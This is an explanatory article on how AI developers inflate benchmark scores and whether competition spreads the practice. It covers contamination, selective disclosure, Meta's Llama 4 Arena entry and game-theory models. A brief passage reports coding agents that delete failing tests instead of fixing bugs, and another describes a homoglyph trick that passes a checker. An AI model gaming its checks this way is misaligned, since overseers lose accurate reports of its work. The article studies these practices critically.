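# Competitive pressure to game AI benchmarks: when one developer's manipulation pushes rivals to follow

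## What is benchmark gaming, and why does a rank matter to a developer?

Benchmark gaming means raising an AI model's score on a standard test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. People in the industry also call it benchmaxxing. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta compete partly on these scores. If one inflates its results, honest rivals may lose business until they do the same, and all may end up worse off.

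A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and links them to two turning points in the field. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and funding dried up. In 2012, a neural network beat its competitors by a wide margin at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and the deep learning boom began.

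DeepSWE, a programming benchmark from the company Datacurve, is a typical current example. It has 113 tasks across 91 open-source software projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The model works as an agent, using tools to carry out each task in many steps, inside a sealed environment without internet access. A hand-written program then checks whether the resulting software behaves as it should. Each model attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass.

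A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, based on their benchmark scores or on users' votes. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), for example, asks visitors which of two answers they prefer. The evaluator is the organisation that builds or runs a benchmark or leaderboard. Readers of a leaderboard want to know a model's latent capability, the general ability that a score is meant to reflect and that outsiders cannot see directly.

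Most scores reach the public through the developers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. The announcements drew on 231 different benchmarks, and 63.2% of those each appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers usually choose which benchmarks to report, which makes their models hard to compare. This doesn't prove cheating, since a company that sells a coding model has an innocent reason to publish coding scores. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, saturated.

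### From tuning to fraud

The mildest way to raise an agent's score is to tune its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, sets its time limits and controls when it can retry. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, warns that its scores compare pairs of model and harness, because no model is tested without a harness. The harness can make a large difference. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, cites researchers who gained 10.7 percentage points by giving the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, a better harness.

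Hardly anyone objects to such tuning as long as customers can use the same set-up. Marie objects to unequal comparisons, in which a developer may give its new model the newest harness and the most computing time, then set the result beside older or lower-effort scores for its rivals. In the first week of September 2026, four developers published DeepSWE scores between 67.4% and 75.4%. The scores came from different set-ups, but readers could easily take them for one experiment. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own model Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Since Meta gave its rival's model the higher score, sloppy comparison is a better explanation there than sabotage.

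The next practice is training on the test task, in which the developer trains the model on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but doesn't contain its items. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that choosing training examples that closely mimic the test already defeats the purpose of evaluation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) instead draws the line at the test items themselves, using "benchmaxxing" for optimization toward a benchmark without them and "benchleaking" for cases where they enter the training data.

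Training a model for a benchmark isn't gaming if it makes the model more useful, as it may when the benchmark resembles customers' work. Evaluators can check by testing the model on new tasks of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) recounts how researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They wrote a new version that no model could have seen, and some models did up to 8% worse on it. Evaluators can also cancel out the advantage of earlier practice with a protocol called tune-before-test, in which they train every model on the same task data before scoring it.

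Selective disclosure means testing several versions or settings and publishing only the best result. Each number may be genuine. Suppose a model's score varies between runs around a true average of 60, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who runs it ten times and publishes the best run can expect to report about 63. Disclosing the other nine runs would fix the problem, so critics object more to the secrecy than to the repetition.

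Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen through carelessness. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) points out that public test questions spread across the web and that a developer has to make an active effort to keep them out of its training data. Finding that a model has memorized test items therefore does not show whether anyone put them there on purpose. Nick Heiner works for the data company Surge, which has a stake in the debate because it runs its own writing benchmark.

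Deliberate contamination can raise scores with little data, though. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled trial with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.47% across six benchmarks. When the researchers instead used 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the six benchmarks, it averaged 53.27%. Clean training on 1.2 million examples brought the average to 61.18%, so contamination produced more than half as much improvement with about 1% of the data. An evaluator can keep some test items secret from developers, as a private holdout, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that this prevents only one kind of score inflation.

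At the far end of the range, a developer submits a special version that customers do not get, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena in 2025. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds collusion, in which an evaluator builds a test to suit a particular developer's model. Heiner also repeats hearsay that developers have paid voters to favour their models on Arena, with a hidden signal in the text showing which answer to pick. Few people would defend any of this, but cases in the middle of the range are contested because the same act can be practice, carelessness or deceit, depending on how it affects the model's ability and what the developer discloses.

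### A higher score without a better model

Heiner gives an example from IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. One item asks for a story and limits how often the capital letter I may appear. The checking program only counts the letter and does not check that the response is a story. The Cyrillic alphabet has a capital that looks identical but has a different computer code, so a response that swaps one for the other gets full marks. A developer who trained a model to make this swap would raise its score without improving its stories.

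Contamination can do the same on a larger scale. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 100% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model could also write out 96% of those problems, with their reference solutions, without being shown them. If it gets no credit for these problems, its score falls to 3.66%. That figure is a lower bound on its skill, since the model might have solved many of them without recalling the solutions, but the 100% score can't show how many.

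Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual shorthand for such cases. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Models sometimes cheat on tests without being directed to, which is different from gaming by their developers. *ImpossibleBench*, a study of coding agents that exploit their tests, gives the example of an agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The agent's developer may not have expected this. Competitive pressure acts on companies, so only gaming by developers is relevant to whether rivals push each other to game benchmarks.

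### What a high rank brings

A rank matters to a developer first because users rely on leaderboards. According to Heiner, AI now has an enormous audience that needs help choosing, and people can recognise a popular leaderboard without the time and expertise needed to judge a benchmark's methods. He says he could not judge a benchmark himself without studying it in detail.

Even an expert would struggle to check whether a model earned its score. *Benchmark Contamination* compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key. Examiners cannot see what an AI model was trained on, and developers seldom volunteer this information. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a survey from October 2024 in which only 9 of 30 prominent models came with any information about overlap between training and test data.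 *Benchmarking is Broken* observes that AI benchmarks also lack the safeguards of a serious human exam, such as proctors and identity checks.

A high rank also makes news. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, wrote that it looked like a historic release because of its high benchmark scores. Moonshot had not yet made the model available for download. The same headline mentioned allegations about paid influencers, so some of the attention was unwelcome. Investors and job-seeking researchers also read this coverage, so a developer can reasonably expect a good rank to help with raising money and hiring. This is an inference from who reads the coverage, and the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

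On Polymarket, a prediction market, people even bet each month on which company will top Arena's text leaderboard. The monthly volumes in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million between August 2025 and October 2026, with a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025. The winning developer gets no prize from these bets, but they give another group of people a stake in who comes first, however well the ranking measures quality.

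High scores also have drawbacks. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on the website of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, a label that brings extra obligations. Developers also use benchmarks to guide training, so a developer that inflates its scores without keeping accurate ones for internal use may mislead itself.

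### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory can help show whether such rewards would drive developers to game benchmarks. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally good models and compete in a market worth 10 units of profit. If their scores match, each earns 5. If only one of them games, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. Gaming costs 2 units in staff time, computing and risk to reputation. These numbers are invented to show the structure of the incentives. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's.

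| | B stays honest | B games |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A games** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A's best response is the choice that earns A the most, given what B does. If B stays honest, A earns 7 by gaming and 5 by staying honest. If B games, A earns 3 by gaming and 1 by staying honest. Gaming is better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, which means a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The same holds for B, so both game. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet each earns 3, when both would have earned 5 by staying honest. Economists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

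A small change in the assumptions would overturn this result. A developer that games the benchmark gains 4 units of the market, whether or not its rival also games. If the cost of gaming rose from 2 to anything above 4, perhaps because buyers punish developers caught doing it, honesty would become the dominant strategy.

A race to the bottom would mean that developers keep answering each other's inflated scores with more inflation until all have spent resources on it and none has moved up the ranking. In the table, the two models remain tied, as they should be, and the only loss is the 4 units that the developers spend between them. This can happen even if buyers don't believe the scores. If buyers expect inflation and discount for it, a developer that stays honest looks worse than it is. Economists use the term signal jamming for this situation, in which everyone spends resources on inflation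 that fools nobody. If some developers game harder than others and buyers cannot tell which, the ranking becomes wrong and customers choose the worse product.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a common model of such a race, one developer's gaming does not push another to game. If developer A gains 2 units from gaming whether or not developer B games, A would game even against an honest rival. Gaming spreads from one developer to the next only if their choices are strategic complements, meaning that gaming becomes more attractive to each developer as more of the others do it. There may be a tipping point, a share of rivals who must be gaming before an honest developer gains by joining them. Proof that many developers game would therefore not establish whether they do so because their rivals do, or whether they would all be better off if everyone stopped.

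## What evidence shows that AI developers game benchmarks?

The clearest case of benchmark gaming by a large AI developer is Meta's launch of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Most of the other evidence is weaker. Proof of gaming has to show that a published score overstated the performance of the model customers could use, and that the developer caused the overstatement. Much of what critics have found shows only an advantage that the rules allowed, or gives grounds only for suspicion.

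### A special version for the leaderboard

Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick by citing its second place on Chatbot Arena. The AI news site The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that people who tried Maverick elsewhere got clearly different results, even with the instructions Meta recommended. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version" on the leaderboard. LMArena, which ran Chatbot Arena, then published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The experimental version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the version that the public could download, it ranked 32nd.

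The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference, because scores on the leaderboard are often so close that a small drop can move a model down many places. Presentation probably explains only part of the difference. The experimental version still came fifth with LMArena's style control switched on, a setting meant to discount length and formatting.

Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta included the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, and that the leaderboard's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But Meta did not warn that the result did not apply to the freely available model. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog, LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to update its rules.

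Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied claims that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that had not yet set them up properly. No evidence has emerged that Meta trained Llama 4 this way, but his denial did not address the special version.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he was speaking as a senior colleague rather than a participant. But according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Meta itself later admitted that it had used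 specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. This admission proves that Meta gamed the benchmarks, even if it broke no written rule.

The harm to Meta is harder to measure. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. But Llama 4 had also disappointed people for other reasons, so Meta might have reorganised even if it had never entered a special version. On a test of understanding long stories, run by the website Fiction.live, Maverick scored 28.1% at a length of 120,000 tokens (word fragments), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

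The loss of credibility is easier to trace to the gaming itself. When Meta released Muse Spark a year later, Kahn wrote in *Fortune* that the model seemed to make the company competitive again if independent experts could confirm its scores, and reminded readers what had happened with Llama 4. A company that had never gamed a benchmark would have faced less doubt over the same scores.

### Choosing the best of many versions

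The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta tried. Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena leading up to the launch. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how voters rated them, and publish only the one they liked best.

The study covers about 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers, with leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025. LMArena's public data left out the private models, so between January and March 2025 the researchers ran a program that visited Chatbot Arena about 150 times a day and asked the anonymous models who they were. This did not distort the ranking, because LMArena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and seven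 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, but none from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. The researchers had to correct for some LMArena models that identified themselves as ChatGPT. Meta was also preparing for Llama 4 during the three months, so another company might have ranked first in a different period.

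Cohere staff led the study, and the company competes on the same leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say they began the work after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than models from bigger companies. Their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. The conflict of interest is a reason to check their numbers, and LMArena did so publicly.

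#### How much does the best score exaggerate?

Selective disclosure inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single score has a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation too high. With ten scores, the chance that at least one is that high is 82%, because the chance that none is equals 0.841 to the power of ten, or about 18%. On average, the highest of ten scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level, and the highest of 27 is about 2.0 above it.

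Chatbot Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model to convert the results of pairwise contests into ratings. If one model leads another by 50 points, voters who don't declare a tie should prefer the higher-rated model about 57% of the time, rising to 64% for a 100-point lead. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score's standard deviation is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would therefore score about 13 points too high.

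In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena put the benefit at about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula that Singh and colleagues use for identical versions gives 17.7 points in the same case, but it is an approximation that runs high. An exact calculation gives about 14, so the two sides are close on how much luck alone can add.

The larger figures in the dispute come from a simulation in which the versions differ in quality. In one summary, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but its main text and an appendix report about 50 points from twenty. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since testing more versions should raise the expected highest score. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how widely the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily.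 The objection is fair. A developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points to gain 50 points from twenty versions, and about 65 points to gain 100 from ten.

A little evidence comes from the real leaderboard. In March 2025 the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

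LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the gap is within statistical noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the higher of two scores. The 38-point gap between the different versions is more useful for judging the simulation. Two versions drawn from a population with a standard deviation of 27 points would differ by about 30 on average, so the 50-point gain is plausible, though a single pair of models can't show much more than that.

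#### Is it gaming to find the best version?

LMArena's main defence is that a lucky score drifts back towards the true one as new visitors vote after a model's release, so any lasting lead must come from a better model. Singh and colleagues agree that this happens when the versions tested are identical, but when they differ, the developer keeps most of the gain from picking the best one. If the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 will measure about 42 points above the average after 3,000 votes each, and about 38 of those points will remain however many people vote later.

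LMArena considers private testing a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Private testing does improve the product if voters prefer the version that is also most useful at work, but it can also select for long answers with emoticons if voters like those better. The Maverick episode suggests that this happens, though it doesn't show how often.

Unequal access to private testing is a separate problem. Singh and colleagues simulate two developers. One has better models on average but enters only one of them, while the other tests several in private, publishes the best and ranks higher. They infer that only some developers knew about private testing, because no academic laboratories took part. LMArena answers that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that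 it had helped Cohere test nine models before release since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested private versions before the study.

LMArena also stressed, in its first reply, that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed that this skipped the central point, which is that developers have an incentive to game the leaderboard if they can test dozens of models and release the highest scorer. If enforced, LMArena's rule would stop a developer from publishing one model's score and releasing another, but the developer could still use the scores to choose which model to release.

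Private testing gave developers an advantage, but the rules allowed it, so the 27 versions do not on their own prove misconduct. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not tell how much Meta gained or how it chose among the versions. LMArena has since promised to mark some scores as provisional when a developer has tested more than ten versions at once.

The evidence about other developers is thinner still. In November 2024, a Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model from OpenAI replaced it on the 20th, and a new Gemini version regained the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could develop a new model in a week, so they reasonably suspect that Google had been testing several at once. The sequence also looks like a race, but frequent updates could produce it without either company responding to the other.

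### Practising the test's kind of question

A developer can also prepare its model for the questions that Chatbot Arena's visitors often ask. Each contest sends a visitor's question to both models, so companies whose models appear often collect many questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Old questions are useful because some recur. Of the questions sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

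To see how much this could help, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), changing only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena and keeping the amount of training the same. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with an AI model as the judge. The win rate is the share of contests each copy won against the same opponent, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

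| Share of training material from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while the MMLU score barely moved, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena-style questions. However, a model could become much better at answering real people's questions without learning more facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so its results are not reliable evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with Arena's rankings, at 98.6%. That correlation holds across models in general and could weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena's questions.

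The experiment shows what a developer could do with the data, but not that OpenAI or Google did it. The researchers think it likely, given what is at stake, though this remains a suspicion for any named company.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt looked for signs that developers across the industry were preparing models for benchmark tasks. They compared models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The newer models scored higher for the same amount of training compute, but their advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training before testing.

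In a hypothetical case, an older model might rise from 45% to 60% after the extra training, while a newer one rises only from 57% to 60% because it had already had most of the practice. The newer model's 12-point lead on the first test would therefore come from practice rather than greater ability. In later work, Hardt and colleagues gave every model the same preparation for many more benchmarks, and found that the rankings from different benchmarks then agreed better.

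Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt's result is the broadest evidence that scores rose faster than ability, because it covers many developers. They do not regard training on the test task as malpractice, though, and no benchmark's rules forbade it. The result is consistent with a race in which each developer trains on the test task more because its rivals do, but it is equally consistent with developers independently learning that textbook-style questions make good training material.

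### Answers in the training data

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of how well AI models write software. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, which software engineers had checked by hand. The model receives a description of a fault and must change the program so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

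OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

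That comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little left to measure, and further gains were increasingly likely to come from problems a model could pass only by knowing the hidden requirements.

OpenAI's other reason is contamination, and one of its examples connects the two reasons. A problem from the web framework Django required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not mention. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked out that it might need this parameter by recalling that Django had added it in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

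To find out whether other companies' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized about a problem, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce some of the original solutions or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and solution, including the line numbers of the change, when given only the problem's identification number.

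This proves that the models were exposed to solutions, but not that developers gamed the benchmark, since a model could have seen a solution in the public history of the source project. OpenAI published striking examples but did not estimate how much exposure had raised each model's score, so it is unclear whether the ranking would have changed without it.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. This is speculative, and OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones.

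OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. By OpenAI's account, the best models' scores on the test's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of the public problems were broken, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). If 30% were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Memorised answers or tests that accepted wrong solutions could explain that.

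Developers knew about the problem and kept publishing the scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro result that there was evidence of memorisation. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged some problems in the SWE-bench tests. Ganhotra criticises both companies for continuing to use the numbers. Both companies did warn careful readers, which Meta had not done with Maverick, but news stories and sales presentations that quote a score rarely include its footnote.

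Some developers now also publish results on their own internal tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for its predecessor. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe how it had checked the problems. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the developer has tuned its model to the test.

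A developer's access to someone else's test can raise similar doubts. OpenAI paid to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its model o3 in December 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the test, kept their partnership secret until the launch and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement. *The Benchmark Trap* calls the arrangement a warning sign and concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

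### Scores from different set-ups

The most recent dispute is about the comparison tables in four developers' launch announcements from early September 2026. On DeepSWE, a test of 113 tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led with 75.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 73.7%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 67.4%. Muse Spark led GPT-6 by the equivalent of about one and a half tasks and Fable 5.1 by about nine.

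Marie traced the sources of the numbers in the four announcements. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, and said so. OpenAI's table for another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, repeats a row of four figures from Anthropic's announcement in the same order, which strongly suggests that OpenAI copied them. Marie sees nothing improper in quoting a public result if the source is clear and the conditions are the same, but here the conditions differed and the companies only partly disclosed them.

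The effect on a score can be large. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for its Opus 5, while Meta reported 68.3% for the same model. Google also listed 75.4%, but it had copied Anthropic's number, so its matching score doesn't confirm the result. On AutomationBench, Meta's figures were far higher than Anthropic's. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta reported 46.7% and Anthropic had reported 19.6%.

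These discrepancies suggest different test versions or harnesses, and no developer has had to admit anything comparable to what Meta admitted about Llama 4. Developers could still be suspected of choosing favorable settings, because the published tables don't show how hard each one searched for the set-up that best suited its own model. A company that tested its own model under ordinary settings would look worse in such a table than it deserved, even if none of its rivals had meant to mislead.

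## Why would an honest developer follow a rival who games?

Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, decided not to remove benchmark questions from the text they were using to train a family of language models. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) explain that they weren't sure removing the questions was in their interest, because they would later compare their models with others whose developers had either kept their training data secret or done little to clean it.

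The team had no product to sell. Three doctoral students and four senior researchers did the work over 15 months with public money, and gave the models away. They still worried about how their models would compare, so commercial rivalry can't be the only source of the pressure. Leaving test questions in the training data is also milder than adding them. The team added them only in an experiment, and released the resulting model under a separate name.

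That experiment gives an idea of how tempting it is to game the tests. The team's largest model, with 24 billion parameters, averaged 65.9% across nine English and French tests. A version also trained on the tests' own questions averaged 81.1%, ahead of the larger open model OLMo 2 (79.3%) and just behind Google's Gemma 3 (82.3%).

The damage was modest. As the researchers raised the share of test questions in the last phase of a smaller model's training to 50%, an AI judge's ratings of its stories fell by roughly half a point each for coherence, style and originality, while grammar held steady. The model also improved on some tests it had not trained on, by up to 17 points on a set of health-care questions, perhaps because it had practised the question format. But when test questions made up more than 75% of the material, the model memorised them, and its scores collapsed if the wording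 of a test changed slightly.

### Gaming whatever the rivals do

Godey and colleagues also describe the incentives as a game. Each developer chooses a contamination level c between 0, for no benchmark data in training, and 1, for nothing but benchmark data. If r is the average level among its rivals, a developer that contaminates its data receives

u = m(c − r) − αc − βp(c) − γ

Here m(c − r) is the reward for outscoring rivals, and αc is the damage to the model's general ability. The developer incurs a penalty β if someone detects the contamination, and the probability of detection, p(c), rises with c. The fixed cost γ applies only if c is above 0. A developer that abstains avoids all of these losses, and its payoff is −mr.

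Suppose, for illustration, that m = 1, α = 0.2, β = 1, γ = 0.05 and p(c) = c². Each extra unit of contamination adds 1 to reward and takes 0.2 from ability, for a net gain of 0.8. It also raises the expected penalty at a rate of 2c. The developer should stop where 2c = 0.8, at c = 0.4, because more contamination would add more to the expected penalty than to the net gain.

All developers face the same calculation, so all choose 0.4. Since r is then also 0.4, nobody has an advantage, and each loses 0.08 in ability, 0.16 in expected penalty and 0.05 in fixed cost. Each ends up at −0.29, instead of the 0 each would have had if all had abstained.

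| | Rivals at c = 0 | Rivals at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer abstains** | 0 | −0.40 |
| **Developer chooses c = 0.4** | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| **Gain from gaming** | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The gain from gaming is the same in both columns. Rivals who game lower the developer's payoff by 0.40 whether or not it games too. Godey and colleagues note that the rivals' term cancels, so each developer's decision depends only on the rewards and costs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival's gaming doesn't force a developer to follow.

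The team's explanation of its own choice doesn't fit this model well. The researchers cited other developers' data as a reason for leaving theirs alone, but under this model, contamination would have helped them just as much against rivals with clean data. Perhaps they were explaining why honesty would have hurt them rather than why they made the choice. Or the model may leave something out, such as readers' willingness to forgive what everyone does.

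The model also assigns the fixed cost of 0.05 to the developer that contaminates its training data. But web text often already contains the benchmark questions, and removing them takes work. If the honest developer bears the cost instead, the gain from leaving the questions in rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

Nobody has measured these quantities for the AI industry. Godey and colleagues, who train models, think that contamination probably benefits developers at present, because a lead on well-known benchmarks brings more recognition than good writing does, and because no method reliably detects mild contamination. Their judgement is plausible.

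A more realistic reward formula wouldn't necessarily make a developer's best choice depend on its rivals either. The researchers' formula assumes that scores rise in a straight line with contamination, and they admit that real scores don't. But if the benefits tapered off, the rivals' term would still cancel, as long as rivals' gaming did the same harm to a developer whatever that developer chose.

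Rewards based on win rates come close to this case. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. It studies investment in real capabilities, but the same reward can be applied to gaming. Suppose a developer leads its only rival by 100 points on Arena and can add 50 more by gaming. Its win rate would rise from 64.0% to 70.3%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. If the rival first closes the gap by gaming, the same 50 points would raise the developer's win rate from 50% to 57.1%, a gain of 7.1 points, so the rival's gaming makes the developer's own gaming only slightly more attractive.

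### When a rival's move changes the decision

Gaming spreads from one developer to another only if their choices are strategic complements, meaning that more gaming by one increases the other's gain from gaming more. *Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets* (2018), a paper on sudden shifts in markets, shows that effects on other people's payoffs can't cause such a shift unless they also affect those people's decisions. In the contamination game, the gain from a little more contamination is m − α − βp′(c), where p′(c) is the rate at which the risk of detection rises. This gain does not depend on the rivals' level of contamination, r.

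A different example shows how a rival can matter. Suppose that gaming brings a developer 2 units of extra business. A developer that games alone also loses 3 units, because customers and journalists single it out. The loss shrinks as more rivals game and disappears when all of them do. If s is the share of rivals who game, the net gain from gaming is

2 − 3(1 − s)

A developer would lose 1 by gaming if none of its rivals game (s = 0) and gain 2 if they all do (s = 1). The tipping point is s = 1/3, where the gain is zero.

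One developer's gaming can therefore have very different effects depending on the size of the field.

| Developers in the field | Developers already gaming | Share of rivals gaming, for an honest developer | Its net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | +0.5 |

If one of three developers games the benchmark, a second follows, and the third then gains 2 by following too. With five developers, the other four stay honest. This assumes that the first developer keeps gaming long enough for others to react. With these payoffs it loses 1 while it games alone, so it would have to be desperate, mistaken or less worried about its reputation than the others.

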